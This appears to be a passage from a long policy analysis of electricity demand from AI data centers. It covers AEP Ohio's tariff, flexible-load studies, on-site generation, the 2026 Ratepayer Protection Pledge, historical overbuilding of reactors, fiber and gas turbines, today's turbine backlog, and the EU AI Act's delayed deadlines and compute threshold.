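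| Stage | Central Ohio | All of AEP Ohio's territory |
|---|---|---|
| Requests before the tariff | More than 30,000 MW | No comparable figure |
| Study requests under the tariff | 9,808 MW | 13,023 MW |
| Contracts signed under the tariff | 4,842 MW | 5,642 MW |

Reports that requests fell from 30 to 13 GW compare a figure for central Ohio with one for the whole territory. In central Ohio alone, requests fell by about two thirds at the first stage and by 84% overall.

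In *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026), AEP Ohio's Zach Miller said the rules separate real projects from "tire kickers". The first stage supports this, because a 100 MW data center costs billions of dollars with its chips, and a $100,000 fee would not stop a serious developer that had a site. But applicants also knew the contract terms by then, and some may have left because of them.

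The capacity lost at the second stage is more likely to include real projects. These developers had land and had paid for a study, yet about half of the capacity they requested in central Ohio never reached a signed contract. Some may have disliked the terms, and others may have found that the lines would be ready too late. If all 5 GW lost at this stage moved elsewhere, and none of the earlier 20 GW did, real projects would account for a fifth of the total drop. There is no public count of where the developers went.

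Opponents of the tariff make two arguments that are hard to reconcile. Manufacturers told the Ohio Supreme Court that AEP Ohio never had solid evidence for the 30,000 MW, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), from the Buckeye Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, argues that the tariff treats promising customers as liabilities. But if most of the requests were never real, Ohio has lost few customers. AEP Ohio conceded during the case that the 30,000 MW was uncertain and said the tariff was meant to find out how much would appear. The appeal was still before the court in March 2026, according to Scioto Post's *Battle at the Supreme Court* (2026).

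Ohio is still attracting large projects. In April 2026 President Trump announced a 10 GW data center at Piketon, in the south of the state, and WYSU (2026) reports that AEP's chief executive cited it as one reason for the company's $78 billion spending plan. The data center is almost twice the size of everything developers had signed for under the tariff, so a single announcement can make even a careful forecast outdated.

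AEP Ohio's tariff improves the demand forecast by making developers reveal which requests are serious. The utility's parent company, AEP, had written in planning documents for PJM that customers could not sign until the utility planned a line, but the utility needed signed customers to justify planning one. AEP had therefore estimated likely demand by counting only customers who had land and were ready to sign. Under the tariff, AEP Ohio first studies a group of customers, then plans lines for those who sign.

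### Eight years of payments for a 40-year line

Utilities recover the cost of a high-voltage line over 40 years. If AEP Ohio spread that cost evenly, 70% would be unpaid when a 12-year contract ended. But many data centers share a line, so their combined payments may cover more than 30% of its cost.

Kevin Higgins, a witness for the data center industry, estimated that 6,407 MW of data centers paying a 60% minimum would contribute $2.1 billion in present value over eight years. One new line would cost customers $1.2 billion over 40 years. AEP Ohio objected that the area might need three lines, that Higgins had assumed constant rates, and that data centers might pay less for a shorter time.

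As a rough update, customers with signed contracts for 4,842 MW in central Ohio would pay about $2.2 billion over eight years on Higgins's assumptions and at the higher 85% minimum, plus some payments during the build-up period. AEP's planners thought that 4,500 MW of additional load might require three lines, which would cost $3.6 billion at Higgins's price. The guaranteed payments would then cover about 60% of the cost. The *Joint Brief on Settlement of AEP Data Center Tariff Proceeding* (2025), by AMP and Buckeye Power, two suppliers that share AEP's transmission costs, warned that 4,500 MW could require $10 billion of new transmission. In that case, the payments would cover less than a quarter of the cost.

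Other customers would pay the rest only if the data centers left and nobody else needed the lines. That is less likely for a major line into Columbus than for equipment that serves one campus. For that local equipment, AEP Ohio has a separate rule that a customer who cancels, or delays by more than a year, must reimburse the full cost of what the utility has built for it. This obligation ends when the connection project is complete.

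The tariff's largest gap is that it exempts data centers that signed contracts before it, unless they expand considerably. Those earlier contracts cover 12,219 MW, about two thirds of AEP Ohio's contracted data center load, and have weaker terms. The utility says the exemption could change in a pending rate case. In August 2026 the commission also ordered data centers to notify AEP Ohio before they increase their electricity use, according to The Times Leader's *PUCO takes steps to limit data center power cost increase* (2026).

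### Using the grid's spare hours

Utilities build enough capacity for the few hours a year when demand is highest, and much of it stands idle the rest of the time. A data center that could cut its use in those hours could connect without raising the peak. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), estimated how much new load the existing US system could take if that load were flexible in this way.

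They used hourly demand records for 22 grid areas that together serve 95% of US peak load. To each hour's demand D they added a constant new load L. Whenever the total exceeded the seasonal peak P that planners already expected to serve, the new load had to give up the difference. They then looked for the largest L for which

sum over all hours of max(0, D + L − P) ≤ 0.25% × L × 8,760.

The left side is the energy the new load gives up in a year, and L × 8,760 is the energy it would use if it never cut back. Suppose a grid can serve 100 GW and adds 10 GW of data centers. If other demand exceeds 90 GW by an average of 5 GW for 40 hours a year, the data centers give up 200 of the 87,600 gigawatt-hours they would otherwise use, or 0.23%.

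Across the 22 areas, 76 GW of new load could connect under the 0.25% limit, about a tenth of current US peak demand. A 0.5% limit would allow 98 GW, and a 1% limit would allow 126 GW. Under the 0.25% limit, the average cut lasted 1.7 hours, and the new load could keep at least half of its power in nearly nine of ten affected hours.

PJM's share was 13.3 GW. If about 7 GW of the data centers already in PJM's forecast could switch off at peak demand, the shortfall in its July auction would disappear.

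The averages don't show who has to cut back first. Going from 76 to 98 GW multiplies the total energy given up by about two and a half. If the last 22 GW absorbed the whole increase, they would lose about 1.4% of their energy, or 120 hours a year at full power. A developer that connects early under this system would want a guarantee that later arrivals will not increase its own cuts.

Brief power cuts cost a data center far less than waiting for a grid connection. At September 2026 rents, a kilowatt of Nvidia B200s earned $6.75 an hour. Turning the chips off for 0.25% of the year would lose about $150 in rent per kilowatt, while a one-year delay would lose about $59,000, before subtracting costs. A kilowatt of capacity in PJM cost $119 a year, so avoiding that charge is hardly worth turning off chips. Faster connection is by far the stronger incentive to accept cuts.

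### What the Duke estimate leaves out

Norris and colleagues treat each grid area as a single pool, with no limits on the lines inside it, but a region may have plenty of spare power while the line to a particular campus is full. They also ignore how long power plants take to start and change their output. They caution that their results do not mean the country can stop building.

*Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) models three data centers on a standard test grid with 118 connection points, hour by hour for a year, and includes the power lines. With no flexibility, the grid could host 4,635 MW. Delaying work that could wait raised this by 21%, and moving work between sites raised it by 5%. Doing both raised it by 34%, to 6,232 MW, more than the two separate gains added together.

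This supports the principle but does not confirm the 76 GW figure. The model also sets the size of each data center and schedules the whole year in one calculation, while a real operator has to respond to heat waves and broken lines as they happen. Results for a test grid are weak evidence of how much capacity is available at a particular substation in Ohio.

Physical trials have been much smaller. In Phoenix in May 2025, the start-up Emerald AI reduced the power use of a cluster of 256 GPUs by 25% for three hours while keeping the most urgent work running. Such a cluster uses well under a megawatt. Google made commercial agreements with two utilities in August 2025 to reduce its machine-learning work when their grids are strained.

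Data centers already have much of what they need to reduce their demand on request, including batteries, backup generators and software that schedules jobs. But *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI training can make a grid harder to run. Thousands of chips start and stop together, so a campus can change its demand by tens or hundreds of megawatts in a second. In July 2024, a fault on one line in Northern Virginia caused about 1,500 MW of data centers to disconnect within seconds. Grid operators need to know that a data center will reduce its demand when asked and will not do so suddenly at other times.

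### Making the promise enforceable

A utility can skip an upgrade only if it can rely on the customer to cut back for as long as the upgrade would have been needed. The Nicholas Institute's *Key Takeaways* (2026), which summarizes a follow-up from Duke, recommends that states offer flexible customers priority in line in return for a binding commitment that lasts as long as they take service. The contract would state how much the customer must cut, how fast, for how many hours at a time and how many hours a year.

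The brief also suggests lower minimum charges and exit fees for flexible customers. AEP Ohio's tariff offers no such discount, so a data center that cuts its use for 20 hours a year still owes the same minimum charge, although it may have saved the utility from building a line.

A data center can also agree to accept power cuts only until the upgrade is finished. This lets it start running sooner, but the utility still builds a 40-year line that other customers may have to pay for. A permanent commitment reduces that risk and gives the utility time to see whether the data center succeeds before deciding whether to build.

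Southwest Power Pool, the grid operator for the Great Plains, has focused on controlling large loads and speeding up new generation. According to Climate Solutions Law, the rules that FERC accepted in January 2026 cover new loads of at least 10 MW on lines of 69 kilovolts or less, and at least 50 MW on higher-voltage lines. These customers must supply hourly forecasts, let the operator disconnect them remotely, and change their demand by no more than 20 MW a minute. An AI training campus would probably need batteries or special software to stay within that limit.

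A power plant built to serve one of these loads can get a 90-day study instead of waiting in the ordinary queue. It must be no more than two substations away, and its output normally cannot exceed the load's forecast demand. The connection expires after five years. To stay connected, the plant's owner must apply through the ordinary process, which could require the owner to pay for an expensive upgrade. The plant would still have 25 or more years of life left, so the owner has good reason to apply well before the five years are up.

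Texas made some cuts in electricity use compulsory through Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025 and applies to customers of 75 MW or more. Those that connect after the end of 2025 must be able to reduce their load when the grid operator has to cut off customers to prevent a wider collapse. In an emergency, the operator can tell large customers to run their backup generators or use less grid power. The law also creates a voluntary program that pays large customers to reduce demand before an emergency.

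Senate Bill 6 also discourages speculative requests, much as AEP Ohio does. Customers must disclose similar requests, show that they control the site and pay at least $100,000 for an initial study. The compulsory cuts are a last resort that keeps households from losing power before data centers do, and accepting them does not entitle a data center to an earlier connection. Under the Duke proposal, data centers would cut their power use more often, at ordinary peaks, so that the grid could connect more of them.

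### Generating power on site

A data center can also bring its own generators, usually gas engines, gas turbines or fuel cells. It may use them until a grid connection is ready, during peaks, or permanently. In the Ohio case, the power company Constellation argued that generation beside a data center would reduce the need for new lines. A group of large industrial customers replied that it would do so only if the data center took less power from the grid at the times that matter.

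A developer with chips ready to install can justify on-site generators that would be far too expensive for an ordinary utility, because earlier power lets the chips start earning rent sooner. If the generators cost $2,000 per kilowatt, for illustration, a kilowatt of B200s at September's rents would bring in that much in less than two weeks, before other costs.

The cost of power from the generators depends heavily on how long the developer expects to use them. If they run 90% of the time, recovering $2,000 per kilowatt of capacity over 30 years adds about $8 to the cost of each megawatt-hour, excluding interest and fuel. Recovering it over five years, while the developer waits for a grid connection, adds about $51.

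A campus without a grid connection also needs spare generators. If it needs ten to run, it has to buy twelve to keep running with two out of service. A connected campus can rely on the grid instead, but then the utility has to keep capacity available for it. AEP Ohio requires data centers with their own generation to install equipment that can instantly cut their demand by as much as the generators were producing. Otherwise, a generator failure could push a site's draw from the grid above the capacity it had reserved.

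Lock-in begins once the developer has paid for the generators. Suppose on-site power costs $96 per megawatt-hour, of which $51 is capital and $45 is fuel and maintenance, and grid power later becomes available at $70. The developer would have chosen the grid if it had been available at that price from the start. But with the capital already spent, continuing to burn gas costs $25 less per megawatt-hour than switching, so a generator bought to fill a five-year gap could run for decades.

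If the developer keeps its generators running, the new grid line may carry little power. AEP Ohio's minimum charge would protect other customers from that for up to 12 years, but a utility without such a tariff would have to recover more of the line's cost from everyone else.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to build, bring or buy the generation their new data centers need and to pay its full cost. They also promised to pay for the necessary grid upgrades, to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and to pay for the power arranged for them whether or not they use it. Under the pledge, their backup generators should be available to the grid in emergencies where possible.

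The pledge addresses the right risks, and it covers power plants, which AEP Ohio's tariff does not. But it is voluntary, has no penalties, and does not apply to developers that have not signed. It also does not set how many years a company must keep paying, so a company could claim to cover the "full cost" of a gas plant with either a 15-year or a 30-year contract.

A company that intends to keep its promise can still disagree with a utility's other customers about which costs it caused. Meta signed the pledge in March 2026, but agreed to contribute $331 million in the dispute over Entergy's Cottonwood plant only in a settlement filed on December 4, 2026. Regulators can cite the pledge in such disputes, but customers can enforce it only where a commission or utility writes it into a tariff or contract.

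## Earlier overbuilding and today's shortage of gas turbines

The companies that signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge promised to pay for power whether or not they use it. Eighty-eight utilities in the Pacific Northwest made a similar promise in 1976, when they signed binding contracts to finance two nuclear reactors. The builder never finished the reactors, a court threw out the contracts, and $2.25 billion of bonds went into default. US companies overbuilt on mistaken forecasts again in the late 1990s, first with optical fiber and then with gas turbines. The turbine bust is part of the reason a utility that orders a large turbine today may not receive it until 2032.

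### Reactors in the Pacific Northwest

From the end of the Second World War until 1973, US electricity demand grew by about 7% a year, fast enough to double every ten years. Utilities planned for that growth to continue. A reactor took about a decade to build, so they had to start long before they needed it. Then oil prices jumped, the economy slowed and electricity became more expensive. Between 1973 and 1983, sales grew by only about 2.3% a year. A utility that sold 100 units in 1973 and planned to sell 197 in 1983 would have sold about 126.

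Utilities had canceled about 100 reactors by the end of 1982, and they eventually abandoned every one they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. They did so partly because demand was weak and partly because high interest rates and stricter safety rules, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, made reactors much more expensive. The higher costs raised electricity bills, which reduced demand further.

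The worst losses were in Washington State. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities, set out to build five reactors. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells power from Columbia River dams, backed the first three. In 1976 Bonneville warned utilities that it might not meet their growing demand after 1983, and 88 of them agreed to pay for reactors 4 and 5 even if the plants never produced power.

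By 1981 the estimated cost of all five reactors had reached about $24 billion, several times the original figure. The Supply System canceled reactors 4 and 5 in January 1982. In June 1983 the state's supreme court ruled that Washington's cities and utility districts had lacked the authority to sign those contracts. The Supply System defaulted that summer, in what was then the largest municipal bond default in US history.

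The builder also abandoned reactors 1 and 3, but Bonneville's backing remained in force, so the region's electricity customers repaid those bondholders. Investors in reactors 4 and 5 recovered only part of their money, after years of lawsuits. Both pairs of reactors had the same builder and relied on the same mistaken forecast, so the contracts determined who bore the losses. Entergy's legal opinion that Meta's guarantee is enforceable therefore matters a good deal, although an opinion is weaker than a court ruling.

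Private utilities usually split the loss from a canceled plant with their customers. State commissions often let them collect part of the cost through bills over several years, and shareholders absorbed the rest. Finishing a plant could be just as damaging. The Seabrook reactor in New Hampshire opened in 1990, two years after its cost drove its main owner into bankruptcy.

### Fiber for traffic that came later

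In the late 1990s, telecom companies believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, and the US Commerce Department repeated the figure in a 1998 report. At that rate, traffic grows more than twelvefold in a year and about 2,000-fold in three. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, checked the available records that year and found that traffic was doubling about once a year, which is an eightfold increase in three years. Traffic had grown much faster for a while in 1995 and 1996, which is probably where the belief came from.

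Companies such as Global Crossing, Level 3 and Qwest borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable across the US and under the oceans. New equipment then worsened the glut by sending many colors of light down one fiber, which multiplied the capacity of existing cables. Estimates from 2001 and 2002 put the share of US long-distance fiber in use at a few percent.

That figure overstates the waste. Digging a trench costs far more than the fiber in it, so a sensible company lays many more strands than it needs and leaves most of them dark until traffic grows. The mistake was that many companies dug trenches along the same routes, each expecting to win a large share of traffic that did not yet exist.

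Prices collapsed, and investors lost heavily. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002, and a Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million, a small fraction of what the network had cost. WorldCom went bankrupt that July, partly because of accounting fraud. But the fiber still worked, and new owners who had paid little for it could sell capacity cheaply, so the first investors in effect subsidized the companies and households that used the internet later. Over the following decade, streaming video and cloud computing used much of the fiber.

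### The turbine rush around 2000

Independent power companies were making a similar bet. Federal law had opened wholesale electricity markets to them in the 1990s, gas was cheap, and price spikes in the Midwest in 1998 and California in 2000 suggested that new plants would be very profitable. Some developers reserved turbines in bulk before they had sites for them. In 2002 alone, the US added nearly 60 GW of generating capacity, almost all of it gas.

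A forecast of computers' electricity use added to the excitement. In 1999 the coal industry claimed that information technology would need half of US electricity by 2020, according to Lovins (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. Data centers used about 4.5% in 2024, though that excludes home and office computers. Lovins blames the forecast for hundreds of unneeded power plants. That probably overstates its influence, since most of the new plants burned gas and their developers had other reasons to build, but senior officials did believe the forecast.

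Wholesale prices fell as the new plants opened. Enron, the largest power trader, collapsed in December 2001, and lenders became wary of the whole industry. Gas prices then rose from around $2 per million British thermal units in the late 1990s to more than $8 in 2005, which made many of the plants too expensive to run. Developers paid fees to cancel turbine orders. NRG Energy and Mirant went bankrupt in 2003, and Calpine, which had built more gas plants than almost anyone, followed in 2005.

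Shareholders and lenders bore most of these losses, because the independent companies had no captive customers to bill. As with fiber, later users benefited, and a plant that had bankrupted its first owner could be a good investment for the next. The Energy Information Administration calculated that the average combined-cycle gas plant ran at 35% of its full output in 2005 and, after shale drilling had made gas cheap again, at 56% in 2015.

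### Why turbine makers expand slowly

The turbine manufacturers had a harder time, because a country with too many gas plants has little need for new turbines. Orders recovered for a while, mostly outside the US, and then fell again in the 2010s as solar and wind power got cheaper. In November 2017 Siemens estimated that the world would need about 110 large gas turbines a year, while factories could build around 400. It announced 6,900 job cuts, mostly in its power businesses. General Electric (GE) had bought the power business of its French rival Alstom two years earlier. It cut 12,000 power jobs that December and wrote off about $22 billion in 2018, mostly because of that purchase.

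The companies that now dominate the market have therefore been through two busts. GE Vernova and Siemens Energy are the former energy businesses of GE and Siemens, and Mitsubishi is the third large maker. Many of their managers lived through the 2017 cuts, which may influence them more than the cancellations of 2002. They could have learned from either bust that orders can disappear before a factory has paid for itself.

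High prices also give turbine makers less reason to expand. If a company raises its price by 50%, it takes in as much as it would by selling 50% more turbines at the old price, and it has no extra factory to support if demand falls. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said in October 2026 that the price per kilowatt of that year's gas orders would be about 50% higher than in 2025 (Ehsan, 2026, *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%*). Its power division's operating margin before depreciation rose by eight percentage points to 21.4%.

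Both companies could afford to build more. Siemens Energy announced in November that it would buy back up to €9 billion more of its own shares, according to Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026). By comparison, it reported major investment decisions of up to €2 billion across all its businesses in fiscal 2025, including one for a transformer factory. GE Vernova agreed in October to pay $9 billion for Trench Group, according to *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer* (Martucci, 2026). Trench makes high-voltage equipment, so the purchase gives GE Vernova more to sell to a growing grid but does not increase its turbine output.

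The supply of blades, as well as money, may limit how many gas turbines companies can build. A few specialized foundries cast the blades for the hottest part of a turbine and also supply jet engine makers. A turbine company that doubled its assembly lines would still need those foundries to expand.

### Orders into 2032

GE Vernova had 62 GW of gas turbines under contract in September 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025) and 122 GW a year later. It shipped 5 GW in the third quarter of 2026, and at that pace 122 GW would take about six years to deliver. Its sales match that estimate. In July 2026 it was taking reservations for 2031, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026), and by October it had sold several slots for 2032.

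| Maker | Turbines under contract | Delivery | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 122 GW in September 2026, including reservations | Selling places for 2032 | Planned in December 2025 to reach about 24 GW a year by 2028 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW of orders in June 2026, with 90–100 GW expected by September including reservations | Booked out until fiscal 2028 as of spring 2026, with 2029 and 2030 filling quickly | Adding capacity in the US and elsewhere |
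| Mitsubishi | 35 GW of large turbines in August 2026 | No date given | Plans to double its manufacturing capacity |

The Siemens Energy figures come from S&P Global and from Penrod's *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (2026), which puts the company's lead times at three years or more. The Mitsubishi figures come from Penrod's *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW* (2026). Jaffe (2026) compares the three companies' totals as of summer, but GE Vernova's total includes reservations and Siemens Energy's 69 GW does not. These two totals are much closer when counted the same way.

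A reservation is a deposit that holds a place on the production line until the customer signs a firm order. It works like the options in the opening section, where building a plant for 100 immediately gained 24 on average, and waiting for news of demand gained 18 if the late plant was worth 130. Suppose the firm pays 5 to reserve a turbine, which it loses whether or not it builds, and the late plant therefore opens sooner and is worth 170. With the same 60% chance of high demand, the average gain is 0.6 × (170 − 100) − 5 = 37, more than either of the other choices.

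Buying a reservation therefore makes sense for a utility that is unsure about its data center customers. But reservations also make manufacturers' totals less reliable as a forecast, because some customers will decide not to order. Siemens Energy tries to limit this problem by turning reservations into firm orders within 6 to 12 months on average. Even a firm order may not lead to a power plant, as manufacturers learned in 2002.

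Turbine makers are expanding, but much more slowly than their orders grew. Utility Dive reported in October 2025 that GE Vernova had added hundreds of factory workers and machines. The company aims to produce 24 GW a year, about a fifth more than its latest rate of 20 GW, but it signed orders and reservations for another 20 GW in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Mitsubishi plans to double its capacity. The shortage has also drawn in smaller competitors such as Ansaldo Energia, an Italian maker that has returned to the US market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*).

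The rush shows early signs of easing. GE Vernova signed 11 GW in the third quarter, just over half as much as in the second. One quarter is weak evidence, because a few large customers can change the total. In July GE Vernova (2026) expected to have at least 125 GW under contract by the end of the year, which it could reach with a fairly slow fourth quarter. Penrod reports in *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035* (2026) that Siemens Energy's managers, who have an obvious interest in customers expecting high demand, said in November that it could last through 2035.

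AI's share of this demand is hard to determine. Roughly 20% of GE Vernova's 100 or so gas customers are buying for data centers, and the rest are traditional customers such as utilities. But a utility like Entergy, which is building gas plants for Meta, would presumably count as traditional, so AI's share is probably higher than 20%. If AI demand fell, some utility orders would also be at risk.

### What the shortage adds to the cost of a plant

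John Ketchum, chief executive of NextEra Energy, said in early 2025 that a gas plant that cost $785 per kilowatt in 2022 would now cost $2,400. NextEra is the largest US developer of wind and solar power, so it gains when gas looks expensive. Other plants have cost less. For example, Entergy's original estimate for its first three plants for Meta, with turbine prices fixed before 2026, works out to about $1,400 per kilowatt.

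Higher turbine prices account for only part of the increase in plant costs. If turbines made up a third of a plant's cost, for example, a 50% rise in their price would make the whole plant about 17% more expensive. Labor, transformers and construction materials also cost more than they did in 2022.

The increase matters for PJM's capacity auctions. A plant that costs $785 per kilowatt to build must earn about $191 per megawatt per day to recover that cost over 30 years with an 8% return. At $2,400 per kilowatt, it must earn about $584. PJM's price cap of about $325 would have more than covered the construction cost of the cheaper plant, but it covers only 56% of the cost of the more expensive one. The owner would have to earn the rest, plus running costs, from selling electricity. A price that would have attracted many new plants in 2022 may therefore attract few now, even where developers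 can get a turbine.

The mismatch can sustain itself. Factories closed after the last bust, so turbines now take years to arrive, and customers have to order before they know how much power AI will need. If customers overestimate, turbine makers will face another wave of cancellations and have another reason to be cautious. Memory-chip makers go through a similar but faster cycle.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

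AI companies have better evidence of demand than the fiber companies had. People outside the telecom companies couldn't easily check the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, and it turned out to be wrong. AI companies' revenue and computing use have grown several-fold a year by measures that outsiders can partly check. But internet traffic was doubling every year, and there was still a glut of fiber because companies had built for much faster growth. Demand for AI could likewise keep growing quickly and still leave data centers empty if companies build for even faster growth.

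Lovins thinks the US could overbuild its power supply for AI by hundreds of billions of dollars. He has a good record on this subject. In 1976, when most utilities still expected rapid growth, he argued that the country could manage with far less new power than they planned. He has also campaigned for energy efficiency and renewable power for decades. Some of his evidence from May 2025 is now outdated, such as his point that data centers' share of US electricity had barely risen between 2023 and 2024. His stronger argument is that AI's efficiency improves too quickly for anyone to forecast its electricity use.

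Fiber also stayed usable until demand arrived, whereas an accelerator has a useful life of about six years. Suppose a company spends $100 on a campus, $60 of it on chips that last six years and $40 on a building and power equipment that last 30, and demand arrives five years late. If each asset loses value evenly over its life, the chips are then worth $10 and the rest about $33, so the company has lost 57% of its investment. Fiber that lasts 30 years would have lost 17%. A second owner who bought an empty AI campus cheaply could still do well, but would mostly be buying the building, the grid connection and the right to draw power.

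A glut of chips can end sooner than a glut of power plants because chips don't last as long. If companies own twice as many chips as they need, with ages spread evenly over six years, and stop buying, half of the chips will have retired three years later and the glut will be over. A utility that builds too many gas plants in 2030 will still have most of them in 2050. The gas plants built in the early 2000s had the same problem until cheap gas made them competitive. Overbuilding reactors was even worse, because a half-built reactor produces no power and nobody else will buy it. Data center shells take much less time to build than reactors, so developers should have less money tied up in unfinished ones when demand falls short.

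The largest buyers are also much richer than the telecom companies were. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft make large profits from other businesses, whereas Global Crossing depended on selling capacity that nobody needed yet. Wang and Chen describe AI as a real technological revolution with bubbles in some places. They consider the hyperscalers and the main chip suppliers fairly well supported by earnings, and see more risk in speculative data center projects and highly valued private AI developers. Even so, borrowing has spread, both at Oracle and in the financing of Meta's Louisiana campus.

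Wang and Chen also warn about circular financing, in which a supplier gives money to a customer that then buys the supplier's products. During the telecom boom, the network equipment maker Lucent lent money to young telecom companies so that they could buy from it, and lost both the loans and the sales when those companies failed. Nvidia's $150 million deposit to hold space for its chips at Abilene was far smaller than Lucent's loans, but Nvidia was also paying to maintain demand for its own product.

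As Meta's contracts in Louisiana show, a rich customer protects a utility only for as long as the customer has promised to pay. Credit-rating agencies warned in 2024 that the risk of overbuilding is greatest for utilities already short of power, because they have to build plants for a new customer instead of using spare ones. Lovins proposes that regulators make data center developers guarantee their payments with bonds or insurance. The price of that insurance would give regulators an outside estimate of the risk before the utility ordered a turbine. An insurer might refuse to cover all 30 years of a gas plant's life, and regulators would learn from that too.

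## The EU AI Act, from proposal to postponement

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, will take more than six and a half years from proposal to application, if lawmakers don't postpone them again. That is longer than a gas plant takes from planning to completion, which is about six years. Other parts of the Act took less time, and in 2026 lawmakers added a ban that applied within a year of the scandal that prompted it.

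### From April 2021 to August 2028

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act on April 21, 2021. The draft banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by governments, and set detailed duties for high-risk ones. Classifying systems by purpose works for software that has only one, but a language model can write poems, fix code and rank job applicants, and the draft had no category for such models.

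OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, when the draft was 19 months old. The European Parliament and the Council of national governments were still amending it. They added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Negotiators agreed on the full text in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. The official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), set the Act's duties to start on dates between February 2025 and August 2027.

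On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed changing those dates in a bill called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The bill became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

| Duties | Original start | Current start | Time from proposal to current start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged | 3 years 9 months |
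| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged, with fines possible a year later | 4 years 3 months |
| Telling users about chatbots and deepfakes | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged | 5 years 3 months |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026, for systems already on sale | 5 years 7 months |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
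| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring their older high-risk systems into line, more than nine years after the proposal.

### Where the time went

For high-risk uses such as hiring, the rules apply 79 months after the Act was proposed. Lawmakers took 39 months to pass the Act and bring it into force, the original transition period added 24, and the Omnibus added another 16. Had lawmakers worked twice as fast, they would have saved at most 20 months, and perhaps none, because the technical standards would still have been missing.

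Standards turn a general duty into steps that engineers can follow and inspectors can check. The Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. If a company follows an official European standard, regulators presume that it complies. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025. Their committees work by consensus, the law was still changing when they started, and the subject had few settled methods of testing. They missed the deadline. Many national governments were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

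The Omnibus cites these delays as the reason for postponement. Without standards, a company would have to guess what "appropriate" means, pay for tests and paperwork, and perhaps pay again once the standards came out. Waiting for better information therefore has value, as it does for the builder of a power plant. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that banks, which use AI to judge loan applicants, welcomed the extra time.

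The delay leaves the people whom these systems judge with less protection. The high-risk list covers education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and border control, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. A job applicant whom a faulty system rejects can still rely on privacy and discrimination law, but for another 16 months the system's developer will not have to meet the Act's requirements for testing, record-keeping and human oversight. The Omnibus also postponed duties that need no technical standard. Lawmakers could, for instance, have kept on schedule the requirement that employers tell applicants when they are using a high-risk system.

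Postponement also benefits companies that prepare late. Suppose two makers of hiring software each expect to spend €1 million on compliance. One spends it in 2025 to be ready for August 2026, and the other waits. After the Omnibus, the company that waited can spend its money once, on meeting the final standards, while its rival may have to redo some of the work. Both now have a reason to wait before the next deadline. The late decision made the problem worse, because companies had to prepare for a date that would probably change. Negotiators had expected a deal in April 2026 but reached it in May, after a dispute over regulated products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

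Some systems will escape the rules for much longer than 16 months. If a company first sells a high-risk system before the new date, that system and later copies of the same type are exempt until the design changes significantly. Each month of delay adds to the number of exempt systems. How long they stay exempt depends on what counts as a significant change. A hiring tool that runs on a commercial language model has to switch models when the developer shuts the old one down, typically 16 months after that model's release. If regulators treat the switch as a significant change, many exemptions will be short. If they don't, a company could keep selling an exempt product for years.

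Under the Commission's original proposal for the postponement, high-risk duties would have applied 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028. Parliament and the Council kept only the December 2027 and August 2028 dates, to make planning easier. Companies now know when the duties start, but the duties won't start sooner if the standards are ready early. If the standards are late again, companies will have the same argument for another postponement.

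The case for some delay was good, since the standards didn't exist. The case for postponing every high-risk duty was weaker.

### The compute threshold

All developers of general-purpose models have to document them and follow EU copyright law. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has the "high impact capabilities" that put it in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer can try to show that its model is an exception.

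A common estimate of training computation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training it took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the threshold.

Negotiators settled on the training-compute threshold in December 2023, when it separated GPT-4 and a few comparable models from everything else. Compute was also a practical measure because developers can estimate it before training starts, while experts disagreed, and still disagree, about how to test for dangerous abilities. But as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, regulators depend on figures that developers report themselves.

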